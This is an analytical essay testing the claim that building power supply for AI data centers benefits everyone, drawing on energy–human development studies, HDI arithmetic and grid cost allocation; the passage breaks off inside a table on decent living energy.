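# Whether building electricity supply for AI raises human welfare broadly

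## The argument that power for AI benefits everyone, and how to test it

Data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers, use so much electricity to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models that technology companies and utilities are building power plants and transmission lines to supply them, mainly in rich countries. Supporters of faster AI development usually argue that better AI justifies the cost of this construction. Some go further and count the construction itself as a benefit. They point out that societies that use more energy tend to be healthier and richer, and argue that an industry that pays for a great deal of new energy should therefore leave people in general better off.

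*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) presents the argument in its broadest form. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies, argues that the more energy people have, "the better everyone's lives can be". He wants humanity to first "raise everyone to the energy consumption level we have" and then multiply consumption a thousandfold. He treats intelligence, which AI would supply, and energy as the two basic resources of growth. He wants each to increase the other so that both become abundant, and expects falling prices to pass the gains on to anyone who buys anything. He also expects the gap in energy use between rich and poor countries to close, either because energy production expands massively and everyone gains, or because it shrinks massively and everyone loses. He does not consider that production might expand mostly where it is already high, leaving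 the gap open.

Two years later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the US government to act on a similar idea. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office proposing a national target of 100 gigawatts (GW) of new generating capacity a year. He said this would power American AI and also make energy "cheaper and more reliable for communities across the country". OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the month before, describes AI as a driver of new power generation and predicts that modernizing the grid at the necessary pace "would lower costs for households and businesses".

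The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made a more guarded version of the argument. In *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador (2026) also want a large expansion of supply, but on the condition that data centers "build, bring, or buy the power they need" and pay for the infrastructure that serves them, so that households and small businesses do not bear the costs.

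"Everyone" refers to different groups in different versions of the argument. Andreessen means the world's population. Lehane promises to lift "all Americans regardless of where they live", a much smaller group that already has electricity. Evidence could support the claim about Americans without supporting the global one.

### Premises and channels

Stripped down, the argument has three premises:

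1. More electricity raises human welfare.
2. AI companies pay for electricity supply that would not otherwise exist.
3. The extra electricity, or some side benefit of it, reaches people who gain from it.

The first premise has to hold for the particular people who get the electricity, at the level of use they have already reached. A first light bulb and a second freezer both use more electricity, but they may not improve a household's life equally. The second premise fails to the extent that data centers outbid other customers for power from existing plants, or take the output of plants that someone would have built anyway. Lehane means the 100 GW target to cover ordinary demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI, so not all of it can be attributed to AI. The claim that everyone benefits depends mostly on the third premise, which can be false even if the other two are true.

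The benefit could arrive in three ways. The most obvious is that people use the new electricity themselves, as when a household gets a connection or a workshop can run its machines all day. Cross-country comparisons and electrification experiments help estimate how much such use is worth. Statistics on who uses the new electricity help show whether anyone besides the data center receives it. Lehane claims some benefit of this kind, since OpenAI hopes to connect its on-site power plants to the public grid and pass surplus energy to nearby communities.

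A cheaper or more reliable grid is a separate matter, because people may use the same amount of electricity as before but pay less for it or have fewer blackouts. The relevant evidence is in household bills, capacity auctions and the contracts that utilities sign with large customers. Experiments that connect a village to electricity for the first time have almost no bearing on it.

Data centers also turn electricity into AI services, such as translation, medical advice and perhaps new drugs. In principle, these can reach people in countries that get none of the new power, if those people have a device, a connection and a use for the service. OpenAI quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, on how the services depend on power plants: "The cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy." Cheap electricity would then mean cheap AI. Lehane adds that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in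 October 2025, most of whom paid nothing. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest flows to society. Even if AI follows that pattern, the estimate doesn't show how the other 98% is divided among everyone else. Only evidence on who uses AI, and what they get out of it, can show that. A chart of national energy use against life expectancy can't, because the electricity that lengthened lives in those countries was used for other things.

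Lehane also promises jobs and public revenue. Much of this comes from construction spending, and a large car factory or port would bring some of it too. Researchers can check this promise against local payroll and tax records without a theory of how energy affects welfare.

### Units

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total over a period of time. The usual unit for electricity is the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in one hour. According to Ellis and colleagues, the largest AI campuses draw over a gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts. A campus drawing 1 GW all year would use 8.76 billion kWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

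The distinction matters when advocates compare countries by capacity. Lehane compares the 429 GW that China added in 2024 with 51 GW in the United States. Those figures are the most that the new plants can produce at one moment, so they do not show how much electricity people will get. A 1 GW nuclear plant that averages 90% of its maximum produces 7.9 billion kWh a year, while a 1 GW solar farm that averages 20% produces under 1.8 billion.

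Energy statistics also use the joule, which is one watt for one second. One kWh is 3.6 million joules, and a gigajoule (GJ), a billion joules, is about 278 kWh. Researchers looking for a saturation threshold, the level of use beyond which welfare hardly rises, have produced figures such as 75 GJ of primary energy and 4,000 kWh of electricity per person per year. The first figure converts to 20,833 kWh, about five times the second, but this doesn't show that the first threshold is five times as demanding, because one measures primary energy and the other measures electricity.

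The threshold of 75 GJ of primary energy per person may be no more demanding than the threshold of 4,000 kWh of electricity. Primary energy is energy as first extracted or captured, so it includes the petrol in cars, the gas in boilers, the coal in cement kilns and the heat that power plants waste. The electricity figure excludes all of these. If a country uses 4,000 kWh (14.4 GJ) of electricity per person, all from gas plants that are 40% efficient, those plants burn 36 GJ of gas per person. If vehicles, heating and industry burn another 39 GJ, the country meets both thresholds exactly. Another country with the same kind of plants could also use 75 GJ per person but only 1,000 kWh of electricity, with 9 GJ going into power plants and 66 GJ into everything else.

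The source of the electricity also affects the conversion. The International Energy Agency counts 4,000 kWh from a wind farm as 14.4 GJ of primary energy, but it counts the same amount from a nuclear plant as about 44 GJ because it includes the reactor's waste heat. No fixed multiplier can convert one threshold to the other, because the conversion depends on a country's fuels, power plants and accounting conventions.

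### What an average per person leaves out

Electricity consumption per person is a country's total use divided by its population, and the total includes factories and data centers. In one hypothetical country of 10 million people, homes, schools, hospitals and ordinary workplaces use 4,000 kWh per person a year. In another of the same size, they use 500 kWh per person, and data centers serving customers abroad draw 4 GW around the clock. Those data centers use 35 billion kWh a year, or about 3,500 kWh per resident, so the second country's average is also about 4,000 kWh. Before the data centers were built, the average was 500 kWh, and residents use no more electricity now than they did then.

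Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase the level of human development?* finds that small increases in energy use are associated with large improvements in welfare at low levels of development, but that the relationship no longer holds at high levels. Iceland uses 672 GJ per person and Denmark 122, yet their levels of human development are almost the same. Turkmenistan and Australia both use about 239 GJ per person, but Australia's level of human development is far higher. Aluminium smelters use most of Iceland's electricity, so its average energy use is a poor guide to how Icelandic households live.

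### The Human Development Index

The measure of welfare in those comparisons, and in much of the research on energy, is the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for each country. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each ingredient, which UNDP calls goalposts. A country's score on an ingredient is the distance it has covered between them:

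score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, UNDP first takes the natural logarithm of all three values, because it reasons that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do and be. It measures income as gross national income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries.

India makes a good example because it has just entered the high human development category. IANS's *India's entry into high human development category* (2026) gives the country's 2025 figures. The scores below are calculated from those figures and the 2025 goalposts.

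| Ingredient | Minimum | Maximum | India, 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 72.5 | 0.808 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | 13 | 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 7.3 | 0.487 |
| Income per person (2021 dollars) | 100 | 75,000 | 10,332 | 0.701 |

The two schooling scores average to 0.604. The HDI is the cube root of the product of health, education and income:

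(0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP's own figure is 0.700, the bottom of its "high" category, and rounding in the inputs accounts for the difference.

The HDI formula doesn't include electricity, which can raise the score only through longer lives, more schooling or higher incomes. The formula also gives less credit for extra income as countries get richer. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 0.105 to the income score, while an extra $1,000 in a country at $50,000 adds 0.003. Above $75,000, extra income adds nothing, and nine countries had passed that mark by 2023. When a graph of energy use against HDI levels off among rich countries, part of the flattening therefore comes from how UNDP constructed the index.

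The index also moves slowly. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global score rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, and projects a shortfall about 2.5 times larger in the least developed countries than in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. One weak year doesn't show whether AI's power plants raise welfare, because schooling and mortality respond to electricity over many years, if at all, and many other things affect them in the meantime.

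Like electricity per person, the HDI is an average. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers a country's score for inequality, but the standard figures for electricity per person have no such adjustment. Suppose one person earns $2,000 and another earns $18,000. Their ordinary average is $10,000, and their geometric mean, the square root of the two incomes multiplied together, is $6,000. The difference is 40% of the ordinary average, so UNDP would cut the income score by 40%. It makes similar cuts for unequal lifespans and schooling. The adjustment lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. India's score falls by 30%, according to Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026).

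### Who pays for a power system

A household's electricity bill covers power plants, regional high-voltage lines, local wires, and usually some taxes and policy charges. In parts of the United States, a single utility owns nearly all of this equipment, and a state commission sets prices that let it recover its costs plus a permitted profit. Elsewhere, independent generators sell power to utilities and retailers at a wholesale price. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour often sets that price for all the others, so extra demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour sold in that hour, even from plants whose own costs have not changed. Some regions also run a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year. The cost of the wires, by contrast, is mostly fixed. Regulators decide how to divide it among households, businesses and large loads, a process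 called cost allocation.

A new data center can therefore raise or lower bills. Suppose a utility's wires cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 billion kWh, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for wires. A data center arrives and uses another 2.5 billion kWh. If the existing wires can serve it, the same $1 billion is spread over more kilowatt-hours and the charge falls to 8 cents. If it needs new lines costing $400 million a year, and the utility charges all its customers alike, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. OpenAI hopes to limit the need for new lines by cutting its data centers' consumption at peak times, since utilities size their grids for the peak. Where new lines are needed, Ellis and colleagues would charge the $400 million to the data center's owner.

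## Comparisons across countries of energy use and human development

Most of the evidence that more energy makes life better comes from scatter plots that compare countries' energy use per person with how well their people live. Well-being rises steeply with energy use among poor countries, but rich countries have similar levels of well-being despite using very different amounts of energy. Most new data centers are being built in countries on this flat part of the plot, so the pattern matters a good deal for the claim that powering AI benefits everyone.

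A plot of energy use against human development across countries shows only an association, regardless of the curve fitted to it. Energy may make people healthier and richer, richer people may buy more energy, or a capable government may increase both energy use and human development. Experiments are better for distinguishing these explanations.

### Where the dots level off

The 4,000 kWh figure comes from *Global Energy Futures and Human Development* (Pasternak, 2000), by a researcher at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He plotted the HDI against electricity consumption per person in 60 populous countries, home to about 90% of the world's people, using 1997 data. Every country above 5,000 kWh a year scored at least 0.9, and none below 4,000 kWh did. He found no significant further rise in the HDI above 4,000 kWh, although South Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South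 Africa were somewhat above that level and still scored below 0.9.

Pasternak was mainly concerned with countries that used little electricity. Two-thirds of the people in his sample lived in countries that used less than 1,000 kWh per person. Bringing every country up to 4,000 kWh per person would have raised total consumption to about 2.3 times its 1997 level. He noted that in official US projections, 13 countries already above the 4,000 kWh threshold would account for 36 to 39% of the growth in electricity use by 2020, but less than 6% of the growth in population.

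Martinez and Ebenhack (2008), in *Understanding the role of energy consumption in human development*, doubled the sample to 120 countries and looked at all energy instead of electricity alone. They report that the HDI rises steeply with energy use among energy-poor countries, moderately among countries in transition, and essentially not at all among the heaviest users. Big energy exporters, including OPEC members and some former Soviet states, followed a separate curve. Turkmenistan, a gas exporter, uses as much energy per person as Australia but has a far lower HDI, which suggests that fitting one curve to both groups would be a mistake.

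Jackson, Ahlström, Hugelius and colleagues (2022), in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, estimated how well a country can do on a given amount of energy, rather than how well the typical country does. They took nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply, and fitted curves to the best performers at each level of primary energy use. The data cover 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Garthwaite (2022) in *Study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health and well-being*. Eight of the nine curves flattened between 10 and 75 GJ per person, five of them by 30 GJ. The ninth measure, air quality, kept improving up to 125 GJ. When all nine measures were combined, the best performers reached 95% of the maximum at 74 or 58 GJ, depending on the averaging method.

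Those figures are low partly because they come from a curve drawn through the countries that did best for the energy they used. These include Norway and Denmark, but also Cuba, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. The curve shows what is possible when little besides energy holds a country back, so a country with 75 GJ per person and poor hospitals is unlikely to match Denmark's life expectancy.

Burke (2020), in *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, collected thresholds from 18 studies published between 2010 and 2019. They ranged from 60 to 221 GJ of primary energy per person, with a mean of 132, and 11 of the 18 were between 100 and 150. Burke, who wants rich countries to adopt maximum targets for energy use, interprets this as agreement that a saturation threshold exists. That seems fair, but the mean is not very reliable. The studies' cutoffs for a "high" HDI ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. Some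 studies estimated the least energy on which a country could reach a high score, and others estimated the point at which more energy added nothing. Where a study gave several thresholds, Burke recorded the highest. Under that rule, he would have recorded 125 GJ for the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which is its figure for air quality, even though everything else it measured levelled off by 75.

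Pasternak's threshold is harder to place on this scale because it counts only electricity. He observed that countries with heavy electricity use consumed roughly 7.5 times as much primary energy as electric energy. At that ratio, 4,000 kWh corresponds to 108 GJ, inside Burke's main cluster. But the ratio is a rough average. It was about 4 in Norway, which runs on hydropower, and over 25 in some poor countries.

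The newest estimates differ little from earlier ones. Shastry and Elkind (2026), in *Universal Energy Abundance*, a white paper from Columbia University's energy policy center, plotted 2023 data and found that the link with the HDI weakens considerably beyond about 120 GJ. *SDG Charter 2025* (2025), from the Indian research institute TERI, reports that the correlation has held steady at 0.75 since 1990 among the developing world's largest energy users but has declined among developed countries. A decline is to be expected as rich countries bunch together near the top of the index, leaving little variation in welfare to correlate with energy use. The thresholds also shift as technology improves. Steinberger and Roberts (2009), in *Across a Moving Threshold*, criticized Pasternak and most others for treating the relationship as fixed.

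The United States used 284 GJ of energy per person in 2018, according to Garthwaite, more than the highest threshold in Burke's review. China and Denmark each used about 125 GJ per person, which is above some estimates of the threshold and below others.

### What an extra 500 kWh goes with

Pasternak fitted this curve to his 60 countries, where E is electricity consumption in kWh per person per year and ln is the natural logarithm:

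HDI = 0.0724 + 0.091 × ln(E)

The curve accounts for 84% of the variation in HDI among those countries. If a country goes from E to E + 500, the predicted gain is

0.091 × ln((E + 500) / E)

so what counts is the proportional increase. An extra 500 kWh multiplies consumption by 2.67 in a country that starts at 300 kWh, and by 1.04 in one that starts at 12,000.

This equation has no plateau, although people cite Pasternak for one. It predicts an HDI of only 0.83 at 4,000 kWh, reaches 0.9 at about 8,900 kWh, and passes 1, the highest score the index allows, at about 26,700 kWh. Pasternak found his threshold by looking at where the plotted data bent, without using the equation.

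Burke notes that several researchers prefer hyperbolic curves, which approach a ceiling and fit the data better. A simple one for illustration is

HDI = 0.925 − 100 / E

This curve levels off at the plateau Pasternak saw in the 1997 data. It reaches 0.9 at 4,000 kWh, matching his threshold, and agrees with his fitted curve at 300 kWh. Nobody fitted it to data, and it is probably too high between those two points. At 800 kWh it gives 0.80, while Pasternak's curve gives 0.68.

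| Starting consumption (kWh per person) | HDI gain from 500 kWh more, Pasternak's curve | HDI gain, illustrative curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.089 | 0.208 |
| 3,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 12,000 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

On Pasternak's curve, the gain in HDI at 300 kWh is 24 times the gain at 12,000 kWh. On a curve with a ceiling on HDI, it is 625 times as large. The gain is larger at 300 kWh on both curves, but the ratio depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, so neither ratio should be quoted as a finding. At 12,000 kWh, even the larger of the two estimated gains is smaller than the world's typical annual gain in HDI before 2020.

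Real countries use amounts of electricity close to each of these levels. Moss gives an average of 125 kWh per person for low-income countries and 490 for Mozambique in *Killer graphic shows why high-income low-energy countries don’t exist*. Brazil used about 3,430 kWh per person in 2023, according to *List of countries by electricity consumption*, which uses data from the energy think tank Ember. For the same year, Shastry and Elkind give 5,734 kWh for the European Union, 6,523 for China and 12,551 for the United States.

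A 1 GW data center campus uses 8.76 billion kWh in a year, enough to give 17.5 million people an extra 500 kWh each, or everyone in the US about 26 kWh. Pasternak's curve shows only an association, and the campus uses the electricity itself. If the curve were causal and people got the electricity instead, 17.5 million people starting at 300 kWh each would see a large change in how they live, while Americans would gain about 0.0002 on the index.

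### How much of the flattening is real

Some of the diminishing returns to energy use in these comparisons come from the HDI itself, which can't go above 1 and counts income on a logarithmic scale. Burke recommends measures of welfare that depend less on income, because energy use and national income move closely together and income weighs heavily in the HDI.

Pasternak tested for this problem by removing income from the index, leaving only life expectancy and education, and plotting the countries again. The new fit accounted for 79% of the variation instead of 84%, but the trend still bent at 4,000 kWh, so the logarithm of income can't be the whole explanation for the bend.

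His test doesn't settle the matter, because education has a ceiling too. In the countries that scored 0.9 or more, adult literacy was already between 98.3% and 99%, so it could barely rise however much electricity those countries added. Most of the measures that Jackson and colleagues used have similar limits. Access to sanitation can't rise above 100%, and infant mortality can't fall below zero.

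Still, a ceiling in a measure can reflect a real limit. Once every adult in a country can read, more electricity can't reduce illiteracy any further. But a bounded measure misses benefits outside its scope, such as a treatment that relieves pain without lengthening life, or a shorter working week. An advocate of abundant energy could fairly say that a rich society would use more energy for exactly these things. Life expectancy is better evidence than literacy because it had room to rise. It ranged from 75.7 to 80 years in Pasternak's top group, well short of any biological limit, and the countries that used the most electricity did not have markedly higher life expectancy than the rest.

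Trade distorts the energy figures in these comparisons. National statistics record energy in the country that uses it, even if the resulting goods go abroad. Suppose a country uses 100 GJ per person at home, imports goods that took 40 GJ to make, and exports goods that took 10 GJ. Its energy footprint, which is the energy used to provide what its residents consume, is 130 GJ. A researcher who finds that people in such countries live well on 100 GJ has set the threshold 30 GJ too low, and the rest of the world couldn't do the same, because some countries have to make the imported goods. Burke considers footprints more accurate for this reason, although he left footprint studies out of his review to keep the figures comparable. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag) uses footprints to compare what countries consume with what their poorest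 people need.

Differences in climate and industry scatter the points, particularly at high levels of electricity use. Pasternak suspected that Scandinavians heat their homes with electricity where Americans would burn gas, which would help explain why Norway used about 24,000 kWh per person in the 1990s, twice the American level. His main plot includes only the most populous countries, so it omits Norway and Iceland, and its plateau looks tidier than it would if every country were included.

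He also checked whether inefficient industry explained the countries that fell below the curve. It might for Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, which used between 0.87 and 1.48 kWh for each dollar of output. Eight of the nine countries with an HDI of at least 0.9 used between 0.22 and 0.43, and the ninth, Canada, used 0.70. But Saudi Arabia and South Africa used less electricity per dollar than Canada and still scored only 0.740 and 0.695, despite using plenty of electricity overall. Pasternak concluded that something other than how efficiently these two countries turned electricity into income must explain their low scores.

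The threshold also depends on the aspect of welfare being measured. Brecha (2019), in *Electricity Access Threshold for Meeting Non-Energy SDG Targets*, compared 172 countries using 2014 data to find the levels of electricity use below which countries almost never meet basic goals. Every country below about 400 kWh per person had an HDI under 0.6, and adults in each averaged no more than a primary education. An HDI above 0.7 appeared to require at least 1,000 kWh. These figures don't contradict Pasternak's, because they mark where the steep rise in HDI begins and his marks where it ends.

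Brecha argues that electricity was not merely a proxy for wealth, because his earlier work on health found a less distinct threshold when he sorted countries by income. He also lists ways electricity could help directly, such as refrigerating vaccines and pumping clean water. These examples make a causal role plausible at low levels of use, but none would apply to a country at 12,000 kWh, which already has refrigerators and pumps.

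### The case that rich countries need a lot of electricity

Other researchers find no saturation in the same countries when they plot electricity against income instead of the HDI. They use logarithmic scales on both axes, so each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. *The Modern Energy Minimum* (Moss, Bazilian and colleagues, 2020) did this with 2014 data and found a nearly straight line that accounted for 81% of the variation. With data pooled from eight years between 1980 and 2014, a total of 941 observations, the line accounted for 77%. The pattern holds for large and small countries and for very different kinds of economies. Within Kenya, counties that use more electricity also produce more, though the fit is looser.

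They found no high-income country that used less than 3,000 kWh per person, and the median for that group was 6,720. Energy for Growth Hub, the think tank where Moss works, updates the chart regularly. Its *(Re) Introducing The Empty Quadrant* (2026) uses 2024 data, and the relationship again accounts for 81% of the variation. The title refers to the blank corner of the chart where countries with high incomes and low electricity use would appear. The minimum is slightly lower than in 2020, because Costa Rica and Romania now count as high-income countries and use less than 3,000 kWh. But every country with an income above $30,000 uses at least 4,000 kWh.

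Critics of the chart sometimes overlook that Energy for Growth Hub says it doesn't show direct causation and that income and electricity drive each other. The group argues that a poor country can't expect to get rich without much more electricity, whichever comes first. Moss and colleagues add that frequent outages seriously harm businesses, especially in Africa, and that most electricity goes to workplaces and public services, where people earn their income. Looking only at homes, or only at the HDI, would miss much of this.

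Household data fit the same pattern, with income influencing energy use. *Mapping global income and basic residential energy inequality* covers 186 countries from 1990 to 2023 and finds that a country with 10% more income per person uses about 7% more energy in its homes. This holds until income reaches around $70,000 per person, which few countries have reached. Household energy use evidently keeps rising long after a country's HDI has stopped climbing.

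*A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) reports an almost linear relationship between energy and GDP on logarithmic scales from 1965 to 2018. The paper uses national totals, which makes this weaker evidence for a link between energy and prosperity than it looks. India has a larger economy than Iceland and uses more energy mainly because it has more people, so the totals would rise together to some extent even if energy had little to do with prosperity. The charts of electricity per person avoid this problem.

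Logarithmic scales also make large gaps look small. Iceland produced 48,424 kWh per person in 2024, about 12 times the minimum among rich countries (those above $30,000). The European Union uses less than half as much electricity per person as the United States. The empty corner on the chart shows that rich countries need a substantial amount of electricity, but not that a country well past that amount must add more to become richer. Moss and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that consumption levels off or falls in some countries with very high incomes, and Shastry and Elkind found that energy use per person in the United States declined slightly between 2003 and 2023 with no loss in living standards.

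### How both readings fit the same countries

The two camps disagree less about the data than about what to put on the vertical axis. Moss and colleagues' trend line puts an income of $2,511 a year at 1,000 kWh per person, and 57 cents a day, or about $208 a year, at 100 kWh. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales is

income = $2,511 × (E / 1,000)^1.08

An exponent just above 1 means that doubling electricity use goes with slightly more than double the income. Applied to the same three starting points as before, the line gives:

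| Starting consumption (kWh per person) | Income on the trend line | Extra income that goes with 500 kWh more | Increase in income | HDI gain on Pasternak's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $680 | $1,290 | 188% | 0.089 |
| 3,000 | $8,220 | $1,490 | 18% | 0.014 |
| 12,000 | $36,760 | $1,660 | 5% | 0.004 |

The dollar amounts are rough because Moss and colleagues pooled incomes from different decades without adjusting for inflation, but the pattern is clear enough. Each extra 500 kWh is associated with a similar dollar increase in income wherever a country starts, and a slightly larger one at the top. That increase nearly triples an income of $680 but adds only about 5% to an income of $36,760. The income component of the HDI reflects the percentage increase rather than the dollar amount.

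Energy for Growth Hub is right that income and electricity keep rising together, and Pasternak is right that the HDI levels off. Pasternak also pointed out that incomes continue to rise beyond 4,000 kWh and can raise living standards, and he left open whether countries above his threshold were wasting energy, but he cared more about life expectancy and schooling. Much of the dispute depends on welfare weights, meaning how much an extra dollar for a rich person counts compared with one for a poor person. These charts show little saturation if all dollars count equally, and a lot if a dollar matters more to a poor person. The leveling-off of life expectancy doesn't depend on those weights, so it is the strongest part of the case for saturation.

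Shastry and Elkind want much more energy for low- and middle-income countries, and they repeat that no country has become rich on little energy. They also report that the link between energy use and the HDI fades past 120 GJ, and they warn that a few energy-intensive users can drive up a country's average energy use while ordinary households and small businesses struggle to pay their bills.

Energy for Growth Hub attributes Iceland's position far above the trend line on its chart to smelters and, increasingly, data centers. It describes both as ways of exporting energy that electricity trade statistics miss. Moss makes the same point about Tajikistan, where smelters help push consumption to 1,880 kWh per person while income is only $1,076, less than half the level the trend line shows at 1,000 kWh. He notes that such industries may create few local jobs, and he expects that subtracting their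 electricity would strengthen the link between income and local use. On that view, a Virginia data center's electricity counts as American consumption when it serves American companies, but belongs in Brazil's or India's total when it serves users there.

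## Studies of change over time and of minimum energy needs

A chart of many countries in one year shows how well people live at different levels of energy use, but not what happens when one country uses more. Suppose people in a poor country use 20 GJ each and live to 60 on average, while people in a rich country use 100 GJ and live to 75. If the poor country reaches 100 GJ by opening smelters, its people may gain only a few years. If it instead vaccinates children and pipes in clean water over the same period, they may live to 75 on 25 GJ.

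Shastry and Elkind found that between 2003 and 2023, India, Vietnam and Morocco greatly increased both energy use per person and access to electricity. Botswana, Kenya and Somalia connected many more people with only modest growth in energy use.

The energy use associated with a given HDI has also fallen over time. Steinberger and Roberts fitted a curve of HDI against primary energy use at five-year intervals from 1975 to 2005, using the same 74 countries each time. In 1975, a country on the curve with an HDI of 0.8, then the bottom of UNDP's "high" category, used 110 GJ per person. By 2005, the figure was 50 GJ. (UNDP has since changed the formula and the cutoff, so these scores aren't comparable with today's.) Steinberger and Roberts found the same trend when they removed income from the index, so the shift wasn't just due to economies producing more from each unit of energy.

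World average energy use went from about 60% of the threshold in 1975 to 150% in 2005. Average use rose only slightly, from roughly 66 GJ to 75 GJ, while the threshold fell by more than half. From the 1990s, the world used enough energy for every country to reach 0.8, if countries had shared it equally. The threshold's exact level is less certain than its trend. When Steinberger and Roberts repeated the 2005 fit with 126 countries, the curve looked more like the smaller sample's curve for 1995 or 2000, which suggests that the countries missing from the smaller sample got less from their energy.

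### How much of the gain in life expectancy went with energy

*Your money or your life?* (Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai, 2020) separated growth in energy use from shifts in the curve relating energy use to life expectancy. It covered 70 countries, home to 80% of the world's people, from 1971 to 2014, during which life expectancy rose by almost 14 years.

They began by fitting a straight line across the countries in each year:

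1971: y = a₁ + b₁x + e₁

2014: y = a₂ + b₂x + e₂

Here y is life expectancy, x is the logarithm of energy use per person, a and b are the line's intercept and slope, and e is a country's distance above or below the line. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

Δy = (Δa + x̄Δb) + b̄Δx + Δe

where Δ means the change between the two years and a bar means their average. The part in brackets is the change due to the movement of the line. The term b̄Δx is the change that goes with the country's own growth in energy use. The last term averages out to zero across countries, so the average gain in life expectancy splits exactly into the other two.

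Suppose each doubling of energy use went with 7 extra years of life in 1971 and 5 in 2014, an average of 6. If a typical country's energy use grew by half, that is 0.585 of a doubling, so energy growth accounts for 6 × 0.585 = 3.5 years. Out of a 14-year gain, that is 25%, and the movement of the line accounts for the other 10.5 years. Those inputs are invented, but the real result was similar, at 26%. Steinberger and colleagues repeated the calculation for other possible drivers:

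| What grew | Share of the gain in life expectancy | Fit across countries (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary energy use | 26% | 0.52 |
| Income at market exchange rates | 29% | 0.65 |
| Food supply | 45% | 0.50 |
| Income adjusted for local prices | 53% | 0.67 |
| Electricity used in homes | 60% | 0.68 |

The last column gives the proportion of the variation among countries that the line accounts for. Energy and food fit life expectancy about equally well across countries, but growth in food supply accounts for far more of the improvement over time. The shares add up to more than 100% because each calculation uses only one driver and the drivers overlap. For example, richer households buy more food and more electricity.

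Energy was much more closely tied to income. Growth in primary energy accounted for 90% of the growth in income at market exchange rates, and for 49% after adjusting for local prices. The 90% figure is fair evidence about GDP, but the same data give much less support to a claim about longer lives.

Steinberger and colleagues state that their method shows association and can't establish causes. Anything that spread through homes in those decades and was more common in countries where people lived longer would get a high share, probably including televisions. They also argue that a weak association can rule out a causal link, which goes too far. If energy use lengthened lives in countries where an epidemic was shortening them, or if its benefits took decades to appear, its share could be small even though it mattered a lot.

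Still, the gap between 60% for household electricity and 26% for primary energy is relevant to power plants built for AI, because a data center adds to a country's primary energy use but not to the electricity people use at home.

### What goes with meeting needs on little energy

The curve may have moved mostly for reasons other than energy. *Socio-economic conditions for satisfying human needs at low energy use* (Vogel, Steinberger and colleagues, 2021) looked for possible reasons by comparing 106 countries in about 2012. It set a minimum standard for each of six needs: healthy life expectancy, nourishment, drinking water, sanitation, education and a basic income. It measured final energy, which is the fuel and electricity that reaches users after losses in power plants and refineries, so its figures are lower than those for primary energy.

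Only 29 of the countries met all six standards, and each used at least twice the 27 GJ per person that Vogel and colleagues consider sustainable worldwide. On the average trend, 60 GJ per person was enough to meet all six, but 30% of the countries above that level still missed at least one.

They then tested whether social conditions changed the relationship, using equations of this form:

need met = a + b₁ × energy + b₂ × condition + b₃ × (energy × condition)

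The last term allows the slope for energy, b₁ + b₃ × condition, to vary with conditions such as the quality of public services. Countries with better public services, more equal incomes, stronger democracy and wider access to electricity met more needs at a given level of energy use, and the needs they met depended less on energy. Countries that earned much of their income from oil, minerals and other natural resources did worse.

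When Vogel and colleagues put several of these conditions into one equation, the quality of public services was about as strongly associated with healthy life expectancy as energy use was (standardized coefficients of 0.34 and 0.31). For the basic income standard, energy use had a coefficient of 0.64, and public services had essentially no association. Good public services may partly make up for low energy use in keeping people healthy, but apparently not in raising their incomes.

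They estimate from their model that a country with excellent services, high equality and little dependence on natural resources could meet all six standards on 27 GJ or less. No country has done this, so the estimate is an extrapolation. They also report that faster economic growth was associated with worse results at moderate and high energy use, and suggest that countries may do better if they stop pursuing growth. Three years of growth rates are weak evidence for this, and countries with worse results may grow quickly because they are still catching up.

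### Adding up the energy for a decent life

Another approach is to list what a person needs and add up the energy required to provide each item, without using national averages. The total is called decent living energy. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated it for the whole world in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), using Rao and Min's inventory of basic goods and services.

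For each item, they multiplied an amount by the energy needed per unit. Food is a simple case. A person eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day, and producing and delivering each kilocalorie takes about 3 kilojoules, so a year's food takes

2,100 × 365 × 3 kJ = 2.3 GJ

Cooking and refrigeration bring the total to nearly 3 GJ. Heating 20 litres of water a day takes another 0.7 to 1.6 GJ a year, at 96 to 220 kilojoules a litre depending on the climate. The estimates for buildings and vehicles also include the energy used in construction and manufacturing, spread over the years of use.

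| Category | Energy per person per year (approximate) | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 GJ | Growing and supplying food, a cooker and a fridge-freezer per household |
| Transport | 3 GJ | 5,000 to 15,000 km of travel, mostly without a private car |
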